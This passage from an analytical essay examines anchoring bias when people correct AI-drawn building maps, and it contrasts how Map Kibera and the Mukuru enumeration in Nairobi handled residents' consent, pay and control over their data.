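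Coarse maps can score well without locating homes. Balogun and colleagues tested Google's separate yearly building map using cells 100 metres wide, and it detected 99.5% of the built-up cells. A cell counted as built-up if buildings covered at least 20 of its 10,000 square metres, so a cell with one house was classed the same as a cell with two hundred shacks.

### Anchoring on a draft

People who correct a draft tend to stay close to it and leave some of its errors in place, which is called anchoring. The best evidence for this comes from labelling tasks other than mapping. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), people who corrected a program's analysis of sentence grammar produced lower-quality labels than people who started from nothing. Earlier work cited in the study found that domain experts also anchor, though less strongly.

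People who check a draft leave errors in it partly because fixing them takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked people to check an AI system's labels for tables of emissions data. When they had to supply the right answer for each label they marked as wrong, they corrected significantly fewer labels and left more errors in place. Fieldworkers face a similar choice, since accepting an outline that merges several buildings takes one tap and splitting it means drawing walls. A project could let them flag the outline and have someone else redraw it later. The experiment also suggests that a draft's early accuracy matters less than one might expect, because the accuracy of the labels on the first three screens did not change how people treated the next seven.

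People who edit a draft heavily may still be influenced by it. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that people labelling videos accepted only 24.2% of the software's segments unchanged, but cautions that they may still have adjusted details around a structure the model had proposed. A fieldworker could similarly move every wall of a building on a draft map without asking whether it was two buildings.

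However, students in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions. The examples the paper discusses were easy for people to judge, so the result is weaker evidence about errors that are hard to see.

Mappers check software-drawn buildings unevenly. Frančula (2025), in *Primjena umjetne inteligencije u generiranju zgrada u OpenStreetMapu*, summarises a study by Fila, Štampach and Herfort, who found that mappers had changed 82% of the buildings drawn by Microsoft's software in one area of Nigeria after adding them to OpenStreetMap. He also recalls that after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria, many beginners accepted software-drawn buildings without checking them, and others had to map the areas again. HeiGIT, a geoinformation institute in Heidelberg, reports on the same study in *New Paper “AI-Generated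 Buildings in OpenStreetMap”* and says that across OpenStreetMap as a whole, mappers edit software-drawn buildings less often than hand-drawn ones. In the Nigerian area, the software missed many real buildings, and editing existing outlines does not add them.

Residents on foot should be less prone to anchoring than people at a screen, because they have evidence that the draft's makers lacked. In Korogocho, fieldwork cut the number of buildings on the map by 37%, which would not have happened if the checkers had trusted the tracing. But most of that correction concerned outlines that shouldn't have been there, so it is weaker evidence that checkers find what a draft omits.

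No published study appears to have measured anchoring among residents checking maps of informal settlements. The closest work in progress involves 37 student mappers in Ghana, who edited roads drawn by Meta's software. HeiGIT's *AI-assisted mapping* calls the way people correct such data a "black box". In the study, several students were given the same area without being told. This will show how much their edits differ, but not how far the draft influenced them, because no student in the published design starts from a blank map.

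### Measuring what checkers miss

A mapping team could estimate how many errors checkers miss, with little extra work, by planting some. Suppose it deletes 50 known homes from a draft before fieldwork, and the checkers put back 40, or 80%. If they also add 120 homes that the draft had missed on its own, the draft probably missed about 120 ÷ 0.8 = 150, so about 30 are still missing. This assumes that planted and real omissions are equally easy to notice. Real ones are probably harder, since software tends to miss hidden homes, so the estimate of 30 would be too low. The team could also plant merged outlines, the other common mistake, to see how often checkers correct them.

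A team could measure anchoring more directly by using a draft in randomly chosen blocks and only a map of the lanes in the others, then having an independent team recount a sample of both.

Another approach is to ask several people about each outline. *fAIrSwipe* (2025) plans to do this by having volunteers vote on fAIr's predictions in a phone app before the buildings enter OpenStreetMap. Votes can share a bias towards "yes", but statisticians can correct for it. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a study of labels for photographs, uses a formula that in simplified form is

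*B* = (*A* − *δ*) ÷ (1 − *δ*)

where *A* is the share of people who accept the software's suggestion, *δ* is the chance that someone accepts it without good reason, and *B* is the corrected support. If 70% accept an outline and *δ* is 0.4, the corrected support is only 50%. To know *δ*, the organisers would need some outlines with known answers. Voting also has a limit that no formula removes, because nobody can vote on a building the software didn't draw.

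### What the extra speed is worth

HOT's documentation says that fAIr doubles mapping speed, but the Masaryk test found that fAIr halved it. An earlier HOT experiment, summarised by bo_hot (2021), used Facebook's RapiD editor instead. Its suggested buildings made beginners much faster, and experienced mappers faster after a slow start, with no significant effect on quality in either group. The results may differ because RapiD was more similar to the editor it was compared with than fAIr was to JOSM. bo_hot also warned that faster drafting could give human checkers more data than they can handle. One mapper said they could begin to feel "forced to map what the AI has identified".

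Faster tracing saves only modest time in a single settlement. At the Masaryk participants' average speed by hand, one person would trace Korogocho's 6,444 buildings in about 25 hours, though crowded roofs would probably take longer. Doubling the speed would save 13 hours. Fieldwork takes far longer. In central Freetown, 25 trained mappers from the council and local communities spent three months in the field, according to OpenStreetMap Sierra Leone's *freetown regeneration use case initiative*.

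Speed matters much more for a whole city or an emergency. After the earthquakes near Caracas in June 2026, according to an AWS account co-written by a HOT manager, HOT gave responders fAIr's first estimates of building density and damage within 24 hours, and 451 volunteers traced about 53,000 buildings in under a week. In Freetown, HOT's coordinator Lamine N'Diaye says faster tracing leaves "more time to go to the field". If teams spend the saved time in the field, software could improve the labels even though its outlines are worse than an expert's.

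Careful checking reduces the bias in a draft map but may not remove it. Suppose two settlements each have 1,000 homes, and software misses 5% of them in the spacious one and 30% in the dense one. If residents in both find 70% of the missing homes, the maps will contain 985 and 910. If aid were divided in proportion to these counts, the dense settlement would get 48%, up from 42% without the checks but still less than half. To reach equal shares, the dense settlement would need better checkers or more checking time, because its draft missed six times as many homes.

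Any errors that remain can also return to the software. HOT's fAIr takes its training labels from OpenStreetMap, and its users send their corrected output back there (*fAIr*, State of the Map Europe, 2025). If a user trains the next model on a neighbourhood where checkers left merged homes in place, the model will learn to merge homes, and the next group of residents will receive a draft with the same mistake. Choosing training areas only from blocks that residents have checked on foot would weaken this loop. But OpenStreetMap's edit history can show which outlines were checked only if fieldworkers also record the buildings they visited and found correct.

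## Kibera and Mukuru: who controls the data

Residents can make accurate labels and still have no influence over how people use them. Two projects in Nairobi handled this differently. In Kibera, young residents mapped their settlement on OpenStreetMap, where anyone can copy the data. In Mukuru, a federation of residents counted households and used the results to negotiate with the county government. Both projects collected the kind of data that models learn from, though neither set out to train a model.

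### Kibera: an open map

Erica Hagen and Mikel Maron, who both came from outside Kibera, started Map Kibera in October 2009 with a small grant from Jumpstart International, an American organisation that supports community mapping. They trained 13 people aged 19 to 34, one from each village in Kibera, according to *Putting Nairobi Slums on the Map*, an early account of the project. The trainees walked the settlement with GPS receivers, edited the map in a computer lab and had a basic version online by the end of the year. UNICEF then paid for more training and for the mapping of schools, clinics, informal pharmacies, toilets, water points and places with security problems.

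The best evidence on how this worked comes from research by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain in late 2010. *Mediating Voices and Communicating Realities* (Berdou) draws on 15 interviews with the founders, their local partners and participants. *Reflection on Map Kibera Methodology from a Participatory Perspective* (Musyoki, 2010) reports on group discussions with about 35 people. The study was quite critical, although it was not fully independent, because the founders' organisation, GroundTruth, collaborated on the research and helped to choose interviewees.

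The founders expected volunteers to join for the skills and the cause, as people do in open-source software. But volunteers in Kibera usually receive a fee for attending workshops, plus money for lunch and transport, and many residents rely on this income. The founders soon began covering lunch and transport and paying mappers a small stipend for collecting data. Text-message reporters and video journalists in two sister projects resented this and complained that they did not get the same benefits.

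Mappers also had little idea what the map was for. One told Musyoki that their job was to collect data and enter it into a computer, and added, "What happened after this no one knows." Anyone with internet access could use the map, but most residents could not easily get online. A year after it began, the project had printed only a few copies, mostly for partner organisations, schools and hospitals. The only local opinion leader Musyoki interviewed said that government departments did not use the map, although a community organisation and a radio station did.

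Later accounts are more positive. *Mapping Informal Settlements in Kenya* (Marseille, 2020), a student research paper, reports that the team handed out printed maps and painted others on walls in central places. *Open mapping from the ground up* (Hagen, 2017) reviews eight years of work on schools, security and water, and concludes that sharing data openly built trust and led government and NGOs to increase resources and target them better. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, the mappers' education data exposed gaps in the government's own open data, and organisations sometimes redirected resources or redesigned projects after simply receiving the maps.

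Hagen co-founded the project and interviewed its staff, participants, clients and users, who were likely to view it favorably. The schools example is still persuasive, because a list that leaves out a school is wrong no matter who points it out. It is harder to show that the map caused the extra resources without comparing Kibera with a similar settlement that had no open map.

Map Kibera says the settlement was a "blank spot on the map" before November 2009. This was true of the maps the public could easily use, but Marseille notes that others had already collected data on Kibera's housing to negotiate with the state, and that this data was hard to access. Map Kibera's main contribution was therefore to make information public.

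### Mukuru: a count used for bargaining

Mukuru consists of the settlements Mukuru Kwa Njenga, Mukuru Kwa Reuben and Viwandani. In the 1980s and 1990s, the government leased the land to private holders for 99 years on condition that they develop it for industry. About 230 landowners now hold nearly all of it, and 94% of residents are tenants, according to Muungano wa Wanavijiji's *About Mukuru SPA*. Muungano, Kenya's federation of slum dwellers, is an affiliate of Slum Dwellers International.

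The project began after landowners started trying to clear parts of Mukuru in about 2010. Residents took their eviction notices to the federation's office. Each notice came with a copy of a title deed, so the federation could work out who owned the land. This information about landowners was the first useful dataset the federation and residents had. In 2012, they sued more than 20 title holders, including the former president Daniel arap Moi, and won an injunction against evictions.

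The injunction did not improve living conditions. The federation, its partner organisations and several universities then documented how people lived, and found that residents paid 173% more for water than customers of the formal utility. In August 2017, the county declared Mukuru a Special Planning Area, which froze development for two years while residents, officials and more than 40 organisations prepared a plan. SDI Kenya, the federation's support organisation, says its 2016 profile of Mukuru, which showed the size of the population, helped persuade the county to act.

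Residents then counted every household, which federations call enumeration. According to *Enumeration as a Grassroot Tool Towards Securing Tenure in Slums* (Huchzermeyer, 2009), the Indian NGO SPARC developed the method in the 1980s with people living on city pavements. Slum Dwellers International spread it through visits between groups from different countries. Satterthwaite counts more than 30 national federations, which have documented settlements in over 500 cities. Enumerators also use the count to organise residents, recruiting them into savings groups whose members are mostly women.

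The Global Center on Adaptation's *Locally Led Planning*, a 2022 guide based mainly on Mukuru, explains how residents collect the data. They map the structures, paint a code on each one and mark every door with a letter. MN/R/A/001–A, for instance, is room A of structure 001, in block A of the Riara area of Mukuru Kwa Njenga. Trained residents then interview each household about its members, tenancy and services, so the records link each door to the people who live there. They correct errors at neighbourhood meetings and, if possible, ask university researchers to check the data.

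The numbers mattered most in the argument over planning standards. National standards for things like schools require more land than a crowded settlement has. The planners produced several versions of the plan, starting with one that used national standards, according to *Planning for reality in one of Nairobi's largest 'slums'*, a blog post by the British research institute IIED. Applying those standards throughout would have displaced every resident, while the final version would displace about 13%.

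Since 2020, the authorities have begun to build roads, sewers and water mains in Mukuru, and they have opened a public school and three hospitals. But by late 2022 the county assembly had still not ratified the plan. Most of this account comes from organisations that ran or supported the Mukuru work, while Map Kibera was critically assessed in its first year. The two projects may therefore differ less than they appear to.

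### Who agreed, and to what

In Kibera, a small group of partner organisations decided what to map. Mappers told Musyoki that the wider community had no chance to choose the topics or say what the maps should be for. The project had also bypassed village elders and local officials, and mappers thought this left them without the authority to ask questions. Many teachers, for example, were reluctant to say how many pupils they had.

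Getting leaders' approval first, as the health project did in its seven settlements, makes access easier but does not mean that every resident has agreed. In Kibera, for example, some informal pharmacies sell stolen drugs, and mappers feared that marking them could lead the government to close them, which would cut residents off from medicines they depend on. An elder who approved a health map would be taking that risk on behalf of the pharmacists and their customers.

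Households in Mukuru could refuse to answer the enumerators, but their homes would still appear in satellite images, and neighbours could still mention who lived there.

Residents also can't easily give informed consent to a count when nobody yet knows its consequences. They answered questions to support a plan that would improve Mukuru. Displacing 13% of about 100,000 households would move roughly 13,000 of them, or about 52,000 people if the population is 400,000. During the count, nobody could have told a family whether it would be among them. The count may still have been in most residents' interest, since the alternative could have been worse for everyone. But families who later lose their homes might reasonably say that they had not agreed to this.

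The authority behind a request also affects how free people feel to refuse. Christine Mwelu, who mobilised residents in Viwandani, describes a man who threatened to cut up her team with a machete while they were numbering doors. The team then asked local chairmen to tell people that the work was the government's. This was an understandable way to protect the team, and the county did support the project, but tenants who fear officials may find it harder to refuse a government count than one run by their neighbours.

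### Open data that nobody can recall

As with the Nigerian maps, nobody in Kibera can take back copies of the data. A pharmacist who regretted being on OpenStreetMap could ask a mapper to delete the entry, but the site's edit history would still contain it.

Map Kibera's video journalists found their clips on an election-monitoring website and complained that nobody had asked or credited them. According to Musyoki, they did not know that others could freely reuse what they posted, and their training should have covered this. Residents who appeared in the data probably knew even less about how it could be reused.

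Later uses of the data can also differ from its original purpose. Residents in Ibadan and Lagos who agreed to a map for a health survey, for example, were not agreeing to let Klemmer and colleagues train a model on it. Someone could use Kibera's outlines to train software that detects new structures for officials to demolish. Nothing suggests that anyone has done this, but OpenStreetMap's licence does not restrict what people use the data for.

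A model is even harder to correct than a map, because deleting a label does not remove its effect on a network already trained on it. Developers would usually have to retrain the network without the label, and residents who don't know the model exists can't ask them to.

### How much a map helps an eviction

*Mapping the margins* (da Silva, da Silva and Westerholt, 2024) summarises earlier research which found that digital mapping can expose sensitive places to outsiders and provoke disputes over boundaries and land. How much mapping adds to the risk of eviction depends on what the person ordering the eviction already knows. Mukuru's landowners had title deeds, so they did not need residents' data to find their plots. The residents were missing more information, because they did not know who the owners were.

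Building outlines also reveal relatively little, since anyone can see a settlement in a satellite image. The details attached to them are more dangerous. The federation's form for profiling a settlement records whether its electricity connections are legal and whether it faces a threat of eviction. This information could help residents negotiate for safe power or legal protection, but it could also help a utility plan disconnections.

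The same records can protect people. The Global Center on Adaptation notes that communities facing demolition sometimes count their homes so that they have proof when they claim compensation. In Kisumu, in western Kenya, residents counted slum households from 2005, and violence after the December 2007 election then drove many people from their homes. Huchzermeyer points out that this made the data inaccurate, but suggests that the data might help to identify the displaced. A list of who lived where could also have helped attackers if they had obtained it. A community therefore needs to be able to withhold the records one month and produce them the next, which it can't do once they are public.

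### Who does the work

The Global Center on Adaptation recommends keeping each household interview to 15–20 minutes. At that length, interviewing 100,000 households would take 25,000 to 33,000 hours, or about 3,100 to 4,200 eight-hour working days. Respondents would spend the same amount of time. These figures exclude training, numbering, data entry and checking. By comparison, two annotators outlined Lahore's settlements while working at a desk.

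The guide recommends "some small compensation" for enumerators. According to Marseille, Hagen also came to accept that members in Kibera needed to be paid, because working for free was a luxury there. The seven Map Kibera participants whom Berdou interviewed saw themselves as future professionals and wanted to be paid because they thought the work was valuable. Their reasons don't fit the usual argument against wages, which is that they attract people who care only about the money. Leaders of a similar mapping project in Haiti worried about this.

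Low pay can also affect the data, because it limits who can afford to take part. The Global Center on Adaptation suggests women and young people as enumerators partly because they may have more free time during the day. Recruiting this way could leave out people who work long shifts in the factories next to Mukuru, who may know parts of the settlement or kinds of lodging that others don't. Paying for each completed form would bring in more people but might tempt some to invent answers. An hourly wage with spot checks would probably work better.

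### Landlords, leaders and the federation itself

Most people in Mukuru rent from structure owners, who own the shacks but usually not the land. Mwelu says owners accused her of selling the settlement and feared losing their rent. Owners also had reasons to distort the count, since one who worries about losing rent might hide rooms and one who expects compensation for each room might add some. The Global Center on Adaptation warns that some people will try to influence data collection for their own gain, and that the most vulnerable will lose out if organisers do not know who these people are.

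A 2002 survey cited by Marseille found that more than 80% of Kibera's landlords lived outside the settlement and 57% were public officials. A mapping team that asks officials for permission may therefore be asking landlords, who have their own interests in the settlement. Map Kibera ran into problems because it bypassed local leaders, but involving them would also have had risks.

A federation's influence depends partly on how many people it can claim to represent. The Global Center on Adaptation says a count gives residents bargaining power with politicians by showing the size of their constituency. This gives organisers a reason to prefer a high figure, though it is not evidence that Muungano inflated anything. Estimates for Mukuru do vary. Muungano wa Wanavijiji and IIED's *Achieving Scale, Social Inclusion, and Multifaceted Shelter Solutions* (2021) puts the population at about 300,000,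 while the 2022 guide puts it at more than 400,000. With around 100,000 households, that is the difference between three and four people per household. A model trained to predict population would estimate a third more people if it were trained on the higher figure.

Sharing the results among groups with competing interests can limit this kind of distortion. In Huruma, another Nairobi settlement, tenants and structure owners based an agreement on an enumeration, and it gave every household a place in an upgrading scheme, according to Muungano wa Wanavijiji. Both sides had a reason to check the list, because an invented household would compete with a real one for space.

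Outside evaluations should include residents who were counted but did not help with the counting. In Kisumu, the NGO that ran the enumeration also chose the focus groups for its evaluation, and most participants were enumerators. Huchzermeyer acknowledges that they did not represent ordinary residents, so her finding that the count needs residents' continuing trust reflects organisers' experience more than residents' views.

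### Participation without power

Critics of participatory machine learning argue that consulting people can make a project look fair while leaving the important decisions with the organisers. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing". Sloane and colleagues point out that people already take part in machine learning by labelling images or clicking on websites, often without pay or consent. Short consultations can also become a performance in which experts listen but change nothing. They argue that participation can amount to justice only through a long-term partnership that benefits both sides.

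They also see a conflict between participation and scale. A company wants to use its model in new places at little extra cost, but residents' knowledge applies to a particular place. If the company consults one community and sells the model in a hundred cities, people in the other ninety-nine have had no say. Residents also had no say in most of the 5,000 or more cities that researchers mapped using IDEAtlas's corrected labels.

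*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how British colonial administrators in the 1920s ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs, which made it look as though Africans were taking part in foreign rule. The paper draws on Sherry Arnstein, a planning theorist who in 1969 ranked forms of participation on a ladder from manipulation to citizen control. Arnstein called participation without a transfer of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". A useful test for mapping projects is therefore whether residents could have changed or stopped something.

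By that test, Kibera's mappers had little power in 2010. They saw themselves as employees, and others had chosen what they mapped. Mukuru's residents had more power, because the final plan departed from national standards so that most of them could stay. But the county assembly could still refuse to ratify the plan, so the residents did not have full control.

One reply is that imperfect participation is better than none. Birhane and colleagues themselves want participation in AI to grow, as long as it does not replace regulation and democratic government. Hagen defends Map Kibera on the grounds that open data helped the settlement even though residents did not control every use of it. Da Silva and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of digital mapping in informal settlements and found that mapping had led to relatively little extra direct participation by residents, but had side effects that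 helped to involve them in planning. The review covers only English-language academic work, and many of its African cases are in Kenya and South Africa, so it may miss what happened elsewhere.

Recent work tries to set a higher standard for participation. *Participatory AI* (2025) presents a framework for making AI "answerable to the communities it shapes". University researchers developed it over about two years from theory and practical projects. The 2026 Montreal study took a smaller step by publishing its rules for combining people's answers. But a framework can't force an organisation to share decisions. Organisations will usually do so only if the community can offer or withhold something they need.

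Mukuru's residents had an injunction, an organised federation and influence over elections. Before the 2022 elections, they wrote a manifesto calling for ratification of the plan, and many local candidates signed it, including candidates for governor. The household data strengthened these demands, but it was not the residents' only source of power. Berdou cites similar evidence from India, where a campaign for the right to information helped the poor because it was part of a sustained movement. Musyoki advised Map Kibera to work with movements such as Muungano, but its founders were unsure how to balance advocacy with the neutrality they thought they needed to involve a wide range of groups.

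One advantage of an open map is that others can keep it up to date. According to *Kibera field*, a 2026 post by a mapper, trainees from the UN Mappers Kenya programme went to Kibera in July to map it with their phones. They could do this because no single group owns the map, which also means that visitors can add to it without residents' approval.

### Keeping the data and releasing less

The federations' main remedy is to keep household records in the community and publish only summaries. The Global Center on Adaptation suggests storing paper and digital copies somewhere like a community centre, presenting the results at meetings and never sharing ID or phone numbers. In Mukuru, attempts to collect phone numbers mostly failed because residents refused to give them, fearing that chiefs or outsiders would use the numbers to pressure them.

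Community storage also has weaknesses, because in practice whoever has the key or the password controls the data. A tenant may trust a university more than a committee that includes the landlord. Officials may also want more proof than residents want to give. The guide suggests attaching a photograph to each household's form and issuing an identity card so that the government accepts the data. This would make the records more credible, but also more dangerous if they leaked.

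Releasing less detail reduces the risk, although it also limits what researchers can do. The table shows what different kinds of release would allow.

| What leaves the community | Who could be exposed | What a model developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Household records with door codes | Individual families | Train models to estimate people per building |
| Building outlines with their uses | Unlicensed businesses and their customers | Train a model to tell homes from shops |
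| Outlines only | The settlement as a whole | Train a building detector |
| Household totals for blocks of up to 200 | Few people, unless the table includes rare characteristics | Train a population model |
| Only a model's error, calculated by the community | Almost nobody | Test a finished model |

Summaries can still identify people. If a table shows that one household in a block has a member with a particular illness, neighbours may guess which one. Statisticians often withhold very small numbers for this reason. Publishing a block's population before and after a family moves in can also reveal the family's size, so organisers have to consider what they have already published.

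The arrangement in the last row deserves a trial. A developer would give the federation a model's population estimate for each block, and the federation would compare the estimates with its own counts and return only the average error. The developer couldn't train or tune the model on those counts, so the test would be more independent than most of the tests in earlier sections. The federation would need to limit the number of attempts, because a developer who could test hundreds of versions would gradually learn about the hidden counts.

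Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying those who contribute. They see promise in Indigenous data sovereignty, under which Indigenous peoples govern access to data about themselves. A version for informal settlements could require a new agreement for each new use, so that permission for a sanitation survey would not cover training a model. This would work only for data that the community still holds. It would also slow useful research, and emergency teams might not be able to wait. The IDEAtlas portal compromises by publishing a coarse map and restricting access to a detailed one, but inviting residents into the restricted section does not give them control over it.

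### Whether control affects a model's bias

Once residents have labeled the data, where it is stored does not affect the accuracy of the labels. A model trained on building outlines would perform the same whether the outlines were on OpenStreetMap or in a federation's office. Control over data and an unbiased model are therefore largely separate benefits.

However, control of the data can affect who agrees to be counted. Suppose 200 of a settlement's 1,000 households are subtenants who fear losing their rooms. The table uses invented refusal rates to compare a count that will be public with one that the federation will keep.

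| | Secure households counted (of 800) | Subtenants counted (of 200) | Subtenants' share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records: 5% and 50% refuse | 760 | 100 | 11.6% |
| Federation keeps the records: 5% and 15% refuse | 760 | 170 | 18.3% |
| Everyone answers | 800 | 200 | 20% |

A population model trained on the public count would underestimate how many people live in the kinds of building where subtenants live. In this example, community control reduces labelling bias without improving anyone's mapping skills.

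Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Residents in Mukuru withheld phone numbers, and teachers and pharmacists in Kibera were wary of mappers. But these people mostly held back details, and their buildings could still appear on the map. Distrust should therefore matter less for a building detector than for a model of population or deprivation, which depends on what people say. Viwandani had the lowest response rate in the university health survey, so it would be a good place to compare response rates between a federation's count and an outside team's.

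Resident control of the data can also make bias worse. If residents who most fear eviction keep their settlements' outlines private, developers will train on data from other settlements, and the model will probably perform worst in the places that withheld data, which may also be the most crowded. Residents there may still prefer to stay hard to find, so a gap in a model's coverage may reflect their own decision. An agency that uses the map to distribute aid would need another way to reach them.

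Closed data is also harder for outsiders to check. Map Kibera could show the gaps in the government's school data because both datasets were open. Outsiders can't easily work out why estimates of Mukuru's population differ if they can't see the household records.

Residents probably have the greatest effect on bias when they help decide what the categories mean and what the data is for. In Mukuru, they supplied the numbers and also helped change the planning standards. Similar influence over the 30% rule in Sasa could have changed the labels, whereas a promise to store the labels safely would not.

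A project could test whether control over the data affects who responds. In some randomly chosen blocks, enumerators could offer to keep the records within the community. In the others, they could ask for permission to publish them, and they would honor the terms they gave in both groups. A small, trusted team could then recount a sample from each group. If the first count had missed more subtenants in the blocks where enumerators asked to publish, this would be good evidence that control over data reduces bias. If there were no difference, the argument for community control would depend on consent and safety.
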